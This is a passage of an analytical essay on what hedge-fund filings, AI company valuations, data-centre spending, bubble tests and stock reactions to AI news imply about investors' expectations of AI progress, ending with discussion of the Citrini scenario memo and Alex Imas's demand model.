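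Aschenbrenner thinks that a better-built fund would still have lost more than half its value in July, and that the failure was letting the loss threaten the fund's survival. He also says the crash had no fundamental trigger. Freedom Bunker's mocking *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026) replies that the danger was visible in mid-June, when so many funds wanted these shares that the cost of borrowing to hold them was soaring. Neither explanation involves AI progress slowing down. The criticism is fair as far as it goes, since a manager who plans to borrow has to know who else owns the shares and how they are paying for them.

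A fund that has lost half its money needs a gain of 100% to recover, while one that has lost 67% needs about 200%. Situational Awareness also had to recover without most of the shares that had fallen.

### What the quarterly filings show and hide

Journalists and amateur investors followed the fund through its 13F forms. US rules require an investment manager with at least $100 million in certain listed securities to file one within 45 days of the end of each quarter (Seward & Kissel, *2026 SKRC Compliance Calendar Weeklies Feb 17*, 2026). The form covers shares traded in the United States and some options, but not short sales, stakes in private companies or the fund's debts.

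A rise in a fund's reported total does not necessarily mean that it is buying more AI shares. HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP* (2026) lists $13.7 billion for the end of March 2026, up from $5.5 billion three months earlier. Arkolith (2026), another data site, splits the $13.7 billion into $3.9 billion of shares, $1.4 billion of call options, which gain value when a share rises, and $8.5 billion of put options, which gain value when it falls. More than 60% of the total therefore consisted of bets on falling prices. The form also counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers, which is usually far more than the fund paid for it.

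The June filing had a different problem, which was that it was out of date when it was published. On 14 August the fund reported $20.24 billion of holdings as of 30 June, with SanDisk and Micron the largest at $5.7 billion and $5.6 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026). The fund had sold most of the portfolio to Citadel two weeks before the filing, so anyone who copied it was mostly buying shares that Aschenbrenner no longer owned.

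The filing lists Micron as one of the fund's biggest holdings, but accounts of Aschenbrenner's November letter describe it as one of his shorts, which fell by about 30% in July. The fund may have bet against Micron through private contracts that the form does not cover, or it may have changed its position early in July, but the filing does not show which.

The most recent filing, from 16 November, lists nine positions worth $1.58 billion in total at the end of September. Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, warns against reading this total as the fund's size. About two-thirds of it is call options, and it excludes the Anthropic stake, which Aktiencheck values at around $5 billion, because Anthropic was still private in September.

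NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) cites a CNBC analysis that found all nine positions fell after the end of September. The largest, SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power, lost 58% in October alone. The filing doesn't show whether Aschenbrenner still owned it. A similar fund, Value Aligned Research Advisors, lost 33% that month after losing 44% in July, though Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund VARA Plunges 33% in Brutal October for AI Stocks* (2026) reports that it was still up 13% for the year.

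The autumn fall in AI shares is evidence against treating them as a measure of AI progress. A semiconductor share index dropped 27% between early October and mid-November. In the same weeks, METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. Investors were worried about debt, delays to data centres from Democratic gains in the midterm elections, and a slowdown in AI development after comments by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

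### The November letter

On 24 November, Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter with bolder forecasts than before. He expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research work by November 2027. He also expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to arrive by 2028 unless governments ban it.

IBTimes UK reports that the fund expects Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion on more restrictive assumptions. Analysts expected revenue of $130 billion for the whole of that year. These figures aren't directly comparable, because annualised revenue is sales at one point in time multiplied up to a full year. If Anthropic's monthly sales rose steadily from $10 billion in January to $35 billion in December, it would finish the year at $420 billion annualised but would have taken in $270 billion. The fund's cautious forecast would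 still be about double what analysts expected.

Anthropic shares have been publicly traded since 19 November, so investors can now bet directly on this disagreement. The price fell 36% in six days, from a high of $115.10 on the first day to a low of $73.85. An investor who agrees with all of Aschenbrenner's forecasts would still need to hold the shares through similar moves until 2027.

His view of Nvidia shows how a forecast of fast progress can count against an AI company. He thinks Nvidia may sell more chips than Wall Street expects in the near term but can't survive in its current form for more than a few years. Once AI can improve itself, he argues, it will erode Nvidia's lead in chip design and in CUDA, the software that ties customers to its chips. He thinks more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 could end up worth little. For the long run he would like to own the Mona Lisa,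 because no technology can make a second original, though it isn't for sale.

### Buying the users of AI, or betting against its victims

Other investors also expect AI to improve, and buy the companies that use it. On 1 December the BlackRock Investment Institute made this one of its main themes for 2027. Ben Powell, one of its strategists, said in The Business Times' *Look beyond AI infrastructure boom for next investment winners* (2026) that investors should distinguish the technology from whoever is making money from it. He expects financial, manufacturing and communications companies to show gains first.

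This bet can succeed without a shortage of computing. If computing became very cheap, owners of chip shares would lose money, while companies that buy computing would have lower costs. The bet can still fail if rivals adopt the same tools and competition passes the savings on to customers. The evidence for it is also thin so far. *US-Aktien übergewichtet, KI-Anwender im Fokus* reports that the institute found 26 companies in the S&P 500, about 5% of the index, that use AI without selling it and already report substantial financial benefits. Their profit margins have improved since late 2022, but because the institute picked companies that were already reporting benefits, this does not show what AI would do for a typical firm.

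Funds can also bet against companies that AI may displace. The research firm Citrini has published a scenario of white-collar displacement, and Aschenbrenner has taken short positions of this kind. According to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*, they included the design software company Adobe. Freedom Bunker also lists Cognizant, an outsourcing firm, and Workday, which sells business software.

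In July these shares rose just as the AI suppliers crashed, probably partly because other funds held the same positions. To exit, those funds had to sell chip makers and buy back software companies, which moved prices against the funds that still held both positions. Short sellers can also lose more than buyers, because a share can fall by at most 100% but can rise by more.

It's also hard to predict which companies AI will displace. A software company such as Adobe might lose its customers to AI, or it might build AI into its products and charge more for them. Even an accurate forecast of AI's abilities does little to help an investor tell which will happen.

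### The case against AI shares

Sceptics argue that companies are spending more on AI than their customers will pay back. In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers for November 2026, a record net 38% of respondents (the share who held this view minus the share who held the opposite one) thought companies were investing too much, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* (2026). The survey also found that 52% expected at least one of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to announce a spending cut within six months. If that happened, their suppliers' sales would fall even if AI kept improving. Michael Hartnett, the bank's strategist, advised staying cautious because the survey did not yet show enough fear to make shares a bargain.

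Debt makes the case stronger, because a company that borrows to build data centres has to pay interest while it waits for customers, unlike one that builds out of its own profits. *Bank of America* (2026), a German newsletter's summary of the survey, reports that 38% of respondents named bonds issued by the hyperscalers when asked where a serious credit crisis might start, and 30% named private lending.

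Bad timing can ruin investors who bet against AI as easily as those who bet on it. By September 2026, SanDisk shares had gained more than 490% for the year, even after collapsing in July. Someone who sold $100 of them short in January and managed to meet every demand for collateral would have been down about $490.

### What managers say and what they do

Fund managers in the same survey also name the trade they consider most "crowded", meaning that too many investors hold it. In July, 82% named owning semiconductor shares, compared with 53% in August, 45% in October and 39% in November. These answers reflect what managers think others own, and a manager can name semiconductors without holding any. The August drop therefore doesn't necessarily show that investors were moving out of AI shares, as Mint's *Investors ditch semiconductor bets as AI bubble fears rise* suggested. The July result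 was still a useful warning, since investors started selling semiconductor shares that month.

A separate question about managers' own portfolios is better evidence of what they did. The net share of managers holding more technology than their benchmark (the index they measure themselves against) fell from 37% in October to 12% in November, the steepest monthly drop since 2006. This figure is still self-reported, and it doesn't show how much money moved. The respondents were also less worried than their answers about AI suggest, as they held only 3.6% of their assets in cash and 3% expected a recession.

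On 12 October, BlackRock's institute ended its long-standing preference for US shares and moved to "neutral", which means holding them in the same proportion as the benchmark. Reuters' *BlackRock se montre plus prudent vis-à-vis des actions américaines* attributes the move to possible volatility from AI development. The institute said it was locking in gains and still believed in AI, according to UDN's *貝萊德：美股調降為中立 重新加碼新興市場 看好 AI 建置關鍵瓶頸題材*. It kept recommending extra US shares throughout for investors with a horizon of five years or more. On 1 December, after prices had fallen, it recommended them again for the short run too.

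October's cut was therefore a judgement about the next few months, and it is little evidence of how capable BlackRock expects AI to become. It also doesn't show how much BlackRock sold, because many of its funds track an index and must own Nvidia whatever the institute thinks. Changes to BlackRock's ready-made portfolios for financial advisers show more clearly how money moved. Bloomberg's *BlackRock's $185 billion plan to increase equity exposure* reported that $4.2 billion left one BlackRock fund in a single session when the company adjusted these portfolios in November 2025.

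Buying AI shares is weak evidence that the buyer expects AGI. BlackRock's institute prefers US shares and thinks AI might become the greatest transformation in history, yet it forecasts US growth of about 2% in 2027. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2028, yet his fund held options against Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD in the spring of 2026 and then reduced them, according to Insider.gr's *Situational Awareness*. The options may have been insurance for the rest of the portfolio. Another investor might buy the same options because they think AI is overhyped, or because they expect AI to design better chips than Nvidia's within a few years.

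## How much future AI profit do share prices and data-centre spending assume?

A reverse valuation uses only a price and the return investors require to work out the profits that would justify that price. It avoids the profit forecast that an ordinary valuation needs, which nobody can make for AI with much confidence. People can then compare the implied profits with what companies earn today. The method also works for data centres, because a company that builds one is spending money now for revenue it hopes to collect later.

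### What data centres have to earn

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. If these assets last six years and must return 10% a year, the companies would need to earn about $166 billion a year from them after running costs. That is the yearly payment on a six-year loan of the same size at 10% interest, repaid in equal instalments. If electricity, staff and repairs take 40% of revenue, the companies would need about $277 billion of revenue a year for six years.

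The six-year life and the 60% margin are both guesses. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes that servers and AI chips last only four years. The table shows the yearly revenue needed, in billions of dollars, under other combinations of life and margin, with the required return still at 10%.

| Life of the assets | 40% cash margin | 60% cash margin | 80% cash margin |
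|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 572 | 381 | 286 |
| 6 years | 416 | 277 | 208 |
| 8 years | 340 | 226 | 170 |

Some of the $725 billion is not for AI. According to Wachter and Wachter's figures, the same four companies spent $150 billion in 2022, partly on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Subtracting that $150 billion from the $725 billion lowers the $277 billion to $220 billion.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, apply the same condition year by year. Each year's AI revenue has to cover running costs, that year's depreciation and a return on the money not yet recovered. For $725 billion of equipment written off over six years, depreciation and return come to $193 billion in the first year and fall to $133 billion in the last. Because these costs are highest at the start, a data centre that fills up slowly is a worse investment than the level annual figure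 of $166 billion suggests.

Current AI revenue is well below these amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that pace. That total leaves out a lot of AI revenue, including sales of Google's and Microsoft's own AI products and the extra advertising that AI brings to Meta. But it overstates what reaches the owners of data centres, because AI companies pass on only part of their revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure out of $16.3 billion of revenue, according to IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* If firms like Anthropic rented all the new capacity and spent the same 55% of their revenue on it, they would need about $500 billion a year from customers.

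Wachter and Wachter count $2,452 billion of actual and expected spending by five companies (the same four and Oracle) from 2024 to 2027. Spending above the 2022 level of $155 billion a year needs about $700 billion of revenue a year by 2028, again assuming a six-year life and a 60% margin.

Published estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. In June 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia doubled Nvidia's expected yearly data-centre sales to include the other costs of a data centre. He then doubled the result so that companies selling AI services could keep a 50% margin, which gave $600 billion in required revenue. The same calculation using Nvidia's latest quarter gives about $1.7 trillion. The figure is so high because the calculation requires customers to cover a year's equipment purchases within a year.

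JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that the industry would need about $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to earn 10% on the AI investment they expected through 2030. The required annual revenue is lower if it continues forever than if it lasts for a fixed period. For example, a 10% return on $725 billion requires $72.5 billion a year forever, less than half of the annual instalment over six years.

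Wang and Chen report that Goldman Sachs's model forecasts spending of $765 billion in 2026, rising to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. Advisor Perspectives (2026) cites a later figure from the bank, a yearly rate of $800 billion by the end of 2026. Under the six-year, 60% assumptions, the 2031 spending alone would require another $612 billion of revenue a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) predicts that new data centres, once fully running, will bring in revenue comparable to the spending on them. Revenue on that scale, if it came in every year, would exceed every figure in the table.

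### What Nvidia's price requires

Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, it would make $261 billion of profit a year. On 4 December, after the autumn fall in AI shares, the company was worth about $3.6 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026).

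If profit grows at a steady rate for ever and shareholders receive all of it, a company's value equals next year's profit divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. With a profit of $261 billion and a required return of 10%, a value of $3.6 trillion implies growth of 2.7% a year, barely more than inflation. The same profit would have implied growth of 5.6% in early October, when Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reported a value close to $6 trillion.

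Steady growth is only one path for profits that fits the price. Nvidia would also be worth $3.6 trillion if its profit rose to $392 billion next year and $522 billion the year after, then dropped to about $240 billion and grew by 3% a year from there. An investor who expects a short boom followed by a slump can therefore pay the same price as one who expects hardly any change.

The sales Nvidia would need to justify a given value depend on competition. If its profit never grew, Nvidia would need to earn $360 billion a year to justify a value of $3.6 trillion. It currently keeps 56% of its revenue as profit, so it would need sales of about $640 billion a year, compared with $463 billion at its latest rate. If rivals pushed its margin down to 30%, it would need $1.2 trillion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes valuations of Nvidia, instead forecasts the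 size of the AI chip market, Nvidia's share of it and its margin, and calculates a value from those. His valuation therefore also depends on uncertain sales and margins.

The required return matters as much as the profit forecast. Halperin told Roytburg that AGI could in theory lower Nvidia's share price by raising interest rates. If investors came to expect fast AI progress and raised their required return from 10% to 15%, the same $3.6 trillion would imply growth of 7.7% a year instead of 2.7%.

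Nvidia's value also moves for reasons unrelated to AI's long-run effects. It gained about $952 billion on 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after leaving, according to Sözcü's *Yeniden göreve geldi değeri 952 milyar dolar yükseldi*. The growth rate implied by the formula above rose from 1.4% to 3.4% that day.

The profit figure is less certain than usual. Companies' quarterly results are normally unaudited. In addition, finanzen.at carries Financial Times and Spiegel headlines from early December about a delayed quarterly filing and "material weaknesses" in Nvidia's controls over financial reporting, meaning flaws that could let a large error in the accounts go unnoticed. Nvidia has also promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and would owe much of that even if its customers stopped ordering.

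Those customers would have to keep buying for Nvidia's profits to last. Its data-centre sales run at about $430 billion a year. If chips are half the cost of a data centre, as Cahn assumed, customers are spending about $860 billion a year on data centres that use Nvidia's products. At that rate, they would own six years' worth of equipment by the early 2030s and would need almost $2 trillion of revenue a year to earn 10% on it. Nvidia's share price therefore assumes far more AI revenue than is needed to recover the cost of this year's data centres.

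### The values of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI services to customers, so their revenue better reflects what people will pay for AI. Their valuations also depend much more on future growth. The table compares each company's valuation with its latest quarterly revenue multiplied by four.

| Company | Value | Revenue, yearly rate | Value ÷ revenue | Result for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
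| Nvidia | $3.6tn, 4 December | $463bn | 8 | $65.3bn net profit |
| Anthropic | $1.5tn at its offer price | $68bn | 22 | $0.6bn operating loss |
| OpenAI | $1.25tn, November funding round | about $40bn | 31 | $10.9bn adjusted operating loss |

Anthropic's public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the low of $73.85 a few days later, the fully diluted value was about $1.3 trillion. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, while Melius Research set a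 two-year target of $155.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, to $16.96 billion. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. The value of what the company owed those lenders rose as the company's own value rose. The operating loss of $567 million is a better measure of how the business performed.

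Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover those payments, but it will need much higher revenue to make the later ones. Data-centre owners count these commitments towards their future revenue, so they are also betting on Anthropic's growth.

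Some AI suppliers finance their own customers. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and three other suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, and Anthropic will spend the money on computing. Sales financed this way are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a hospital or a bank.

IBTimes Australia calls the finances in Anthropic's October filing audited, but it is safer to treat the 2026 figures as unaudited. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in such a filing, but companies can include figures for part of a year without one. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes that the October filing left annualised revenue blank.

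OpenAI is still private and publishes no full accounts. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports, citing CNBC's sources, a $15 billion funding round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the first $11 billion had arrived by 6 November. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from the company about the round as of 7 November. The last valuation OpenAI had confirmed was $852 billion, in March.

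Reports of OpenAI's revenue are hard to reconcile. Interfax-Ukraine gives about $10 billion for the third quarter, 50% more than in the second. Yet Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, put its annualised revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. Together, these figures would mean that monthly sales almost tripled within weeks, from an average of about $2.1 billion in July and August to $5.8 billion in September. It is more likely that the figures count different things or that one of them is wrong.

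A reverse valuation of OpenAI or Anthropic has to allow for years without payouts. Suppose investors want a return of 15% a year and receive no payouts for five years. OpenAI would then have to be worth $2.5 trillion in 2031, and Anthropic, starting from $1.5 trillion, would have to be worth $3 trillion. If buyers then paid 20 times yearly profit, OpenAI would need to earn $126 billion a year and Anthropic $151 billion, together slightly more than Nvidia earns now. Selling more shares before 2031 would raise these figures.

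### From investment to economic growth

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the hedge fund Point72, ask how productive AI must become to justify the spending. They argue that managers who care about their companies' value would not invest this much unless they believed AI had made data centres far more productive.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. AI companies buy equipment until another dollar's worth would earn just enough to cover its yearly cost, which is 25 cents of wear and 15 cents of required return. If AI doubles the sector's productivity, the companies want twice as much equipment, so the growth in their equipment is a measure of how much productivity they think they have gained.

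In 2022, the five companies spent $155 billion, which the model treats as replacing a quarter of their equipment, so they must have owned $620 billion of it. Suppose that productivity then rises by a factor of *m*. From 2024 to 2027, the companies have to replace the first year's wear, expand their stock to *m* times its old size, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

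155 + 620 × (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × *m* = 2,452

The figure is about 2.7 and applies only to the AI sector, which the model puts at about 3% of the economy before the boom. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that people on X had misunderstood that it covers only this sector. Across the whole economy, the gain is about 5.4% of GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

The largest numbers come from the model's next assumption, a 50% chance in each of 2029 and 2030 that AI brings another productivity jump of the same size. This gives three scenarios, with zero, one or two further jumps.

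| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26% extra GDP, or 3.3 points a year. But the spending figures support only the moderate scenario. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% chance for each jump because it represents the greatest uncertainty, citing how widely AI forecasts differ. Someone who gave each jump a 10% chance could accept all of their investment data and expect an average gain of about 9%.

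The estimated chance of a jump in the years after 2030 comes from share prices. Dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of its price in May 2026. If investors require a return of about 8% after inflation, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to make up the difference. The model produces that growth in the AI sector if the chance of a jump is 4% a year.

This is the weakest step in the paper. It attributes the whole market's expected growth to AI, and it would give a lower figure if investors accepted a smaller return. It also counts only dividends, although US companies return a lot of money to shareholders through buybacks. Doubling the payout to allow for buybacks would reduce the yearly chance to about 3.5%.

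Jumps also make shares riskier in the model. If investors are moderately cautious and AI has come to dominate the economy, the equity premium rises by about 3 percentage points, while the interest rate on safe bonds rises by only half a point. Investors who expected such an economy would therefore discount AI profits more heavily.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s. Companies may also overinvest in a race, each hoping to win a market that cannot support them all. To test this, the paper calculates the productivity gain each company would need if it expected to be the only survivor. The figure ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a race alone does not explain the spending. Windfall Trust's summary of the paper, *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, notes that the model relies on assumptions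 about market power and the probability of a boom. The model also makes a prediction that can soon be checked, that the AI sector's output will rise from $870 billion a year before the boom to about $2.3 trillion once the equipment bought by the end of 2027 is in use.

### What bubble tests find

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected profits cannot justify. Nobody can observe expected profits, so statistical tests use only the price. They estimate how much of today's price carries over into tomorrow's. For an ordinary share the figure is about 1, which means past prices are little help in predicting the next move. If the figure is persistently above 1, each rise leads to a larger one, and the price counts as explosive.

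Older tests for explosive price growth assume that a share's daily swings stay about the same size. The size of AI shares' swings changes over time, and a run of large swings can look like explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, built a test that allows for these changes and applied it to daily prices of 12 technology and chip companies. Older tests flagged more of the companies as explosive than theirs did. They found an explosive episode in Nvidia's shares from January to August 2024, and the strongest signs of explosive growth in the current cycle in Alphabet and the chip maker TSMC.

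The end of an episode was a poor signal to sell. Nvidia's shares stood at $147 in November 2024, three months after its episode ended, and the company's value later approached $6 trillion. Even after the company lost more than $2 trillion in value in the autumn of 2026, its shares were worth about $149.

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applied a standard test to the whole Nasdaq index and found no episode of explosive price growth between 2020 and 2025, although the same test detected the end of the dot-com boom. This does not contradict Sarkar and Wells, because an index can rise steadily while a few of its members rise sharply. The paper also shows that a new technology can produce explosive prices without a bubble if investors revise their profit forecasts quickly. Nvidia's profit doubled in the year to October 2026, and price tests alone cannot separate growth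 like that from speculation.

Wang and Chen recommend judging each part of the industry separately, using price tests, valuations, measures of hype and payback calculations together. In May 2026 they concluded that the large chip makers had real profits behind their share prices. They saw bubble-like signs mainly in private AI model companies, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They also cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that steep price rises in past industry booms made a crash more likely but did not lower average returns.

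### Large profits without fast growth

In the demanding case for Nvidia, AI customers pay $2 trillion a year by the early 2030s, about 6% of current US GDP. If all of it were new output produced in the United States, it would add about one percentage point a year to growth over six years. That is within the range of forecasts by banks and economists and far short of explosive growth. The US effect would be smaller because many of the customers are abroad.

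Much of the revenue would also replace other spending. If a company pays Anthropic $1 million for work that it used to buy from a consultancy at the same price, Anthropic's revenue rises by as much as the consultancy's falls, and GDP hardly changes at first. If the AI version costs only $600,000, the company saves $400,000 and the economy can produce more of something else, but Anthropic earns less. AI companies' profits can also come out of wages or the profits of older software and advertising businesses, and share prices reflect expected profits whatever their source.

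High valuations are good evidence that investors expect AI to be a large business, but weaker evidence of how fast they expect the economy to grow. Valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion makes as much sense to someone who expects US growth of 2% a year and Anthropic to take over much of the market for office work as to someone who expects growth of 10% and competition to leave Anthropic with a small share of the gains.

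## How do shares react to news about AI?

When an AI company releases a stronger model, some share prices jump and others fall within days. Researchers can link these moves to AI more easily than they can link a company's valuation to it, but a single move can reflect changes in expected total profits, in each firm's expected portion of them, and in the discount rate.

The share from the earlier example is worth 100 in an ordinary future and 500 if AI progress is fast, so investors who give fast AI a 5% chance pay 120 for it. If they raise that chance to 10% after a new model is released, the price rises to 140. But they might also learn from the model that rivals can catch up cheaply. If they then cut the share's fast-AI value from 500 to 300, the price stays at 120, although they now think fast AI is twice as likely. The price also stays at 120 if the fast-AI value remains 500 but the payments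 are ten years away and the news raises the discount rate from 5% to 6.6%.

Event studies remove one source of noise, general market moves. Researchers estimate how a share usually moves with the whole market and subtract that from what it did around the event. If a share that normally rises 1.5% when the market rises 1% instead rises 2%, its "abnormal return" is 0.5%. This method can't show which of the three changes caused the abnormal return.

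### ChatGPT, November 2022

The main event study of AI and share prices is *Generative AI and Firm Values* by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023, since revised). They asked whether investors favoured firms whose staff do work that ChatGPT could help with.

Eisfeldt and colleagues took 19,265 tasks from the US government's database of occupations and had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judge whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. The tools could do this directly for 14% of tasks, and for another 22% with extra software, according to *Generative AI and Firm Values*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of a revised version of the paper. Eisfeldt and colleagues averaged the scores for each occupation, then used millions of public career profiles to work out which occupations each listed firm employs. White-collar jobs scored 40% on average,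 and blue-collar and service jobs 9%.

They then sorted firms into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying the most exposed fifth and selling the least exposed fifth short. Across 2,518 firms, this portfolio earned 0.45% a day from 30 November to 14 December 2022, or about 5% in total. The daily return is 0.44% after adjusting for the market and 0.35% after adjusting for five common patterns in share returns, such as differences between small and large firms, so those patterns explain roughly a fifth of the original 0.45%.

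The gap remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared firms within the same industry and when they excluded technology companies. It was wider for firms with a lot of their own data. In the following months, exposed occupations had fewer job postings and slightly lower wages, while analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed firms. The effects were strongest where AI could do the core tasks of a job. They concluded that investors were mostly valuing firms' potential to replace workers. Part of the gain to shareholders would then come out of wages.

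Not every exposed firm gained. In the first version of the paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues found that finance companies as a group lost value, although the more exposed ones did better than the rest. In real estate, the more exposed firms did worse, perhaps because investors expected newcomers to displace them.

The two-week window also contained other news. On the day ChatGPT came out, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that interest-rate rises could soon slow, and US shares jumped. The adjustments should remove most of this effect, but perhaps not all. Mirova adds that the results depend on how well a language model classifies tasks.

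The 5% is a difference between two groups of firms, so even if it is exactly right, it doesn't show whether investors expected the whole economy to grow faster. Someone who expected only better office software would have bought the same shares as someone who expected AGI. Share reactions to later releases are even harder to interpret. In a conference talk transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026), Schubert says that exposed firms gained again when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but that investors at some point anticipate new releases.

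### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and anyone could download and run it. The large market move came a week later, on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%, losing about $590 billion of market value. The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1% that day and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

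Traders reasoned that if good models needed less computing, AI companies would buy fewer chips. The same news helped firms that use AI. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2026) finds that US firms that had adopted generative AI, or planned to, gained 1.2% more on average than other firms around the model's release. The gain was larger for firms short of money, which benefit most from a cheap model, and for firms with secrets to protect, which can run an open model on their own computers.

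An advance in AI thus lowered the value of Nvidia, the most valuable AI company, and raised the value of its customers' customers. Anyone using Nvidia's share price to measure expected AI progress would have concluded on 27 January that progress had slowed. Traders also seem to have underestimated demand for chips, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly tripled between then and October 2026.

### The Citrini memo, February 2026

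Software shares fell in February 2026, and some commentators blamed an essay for part of the market's losses that month. James van Geelen, founder of the research firm Citrini, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote the essay as a memo dated June 2028. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction" in its preface, which is reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

In the scenario, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI, and spend the wages they save on more AI, which lets them cut more jobs. People who have lost good salaries spend less and stop paying their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans because customers use AI to build their own tools. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026. Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* notes that output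 per hour in the memo is still growing at its fastest rate since the 1950s. Van Geelen and Shah call the extra output "Ghost GDP" because it enriches the owners of computing power without reaching most consumers.

Many economists thought the argument failed. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), Tyler Cowen objects that the income from the new output has to go somewhere, and that people would not hoard it all as cash. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) describes a report in which Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argued similarly that higher productivity lowers prices, which lets consumers buy more, and that firms reinvest or pay out their profits. Flight also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would need far more computing power, which would push up its price until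 people were cheaper for some tasks.

Flight's evidence about jobs is weaker. He noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, but the scenario is set two years in the future.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas, works through the same question with formal models. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, David Beckworth describes the essay as a response to the memo. Imas probably wrote it before the memo, since it never mentions Citrini and is missing from his newsletter's list of posts between mid-January and late March.

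In his simplest model, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners of capital spend 20 cents. Workers get 60% of income, so people on average spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend a fixed amount of 38 whatever they earn. Firms produce only what people buy, so output *Y* has to satisfy

*Y* = 38 + 0.62 × *Y*

which makes *Y* equal to 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Average spending from each extra dollar drops to 23.5 cents. Because people already have most of what they want, lower prices raise fixed spending only to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

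This result depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. The table shows how low workers' share of income can go before output shrinks, with Imas's other numbers unchanged.

| Rise in fixed spending after prices fall | Output shrinks if workers' share falls below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |

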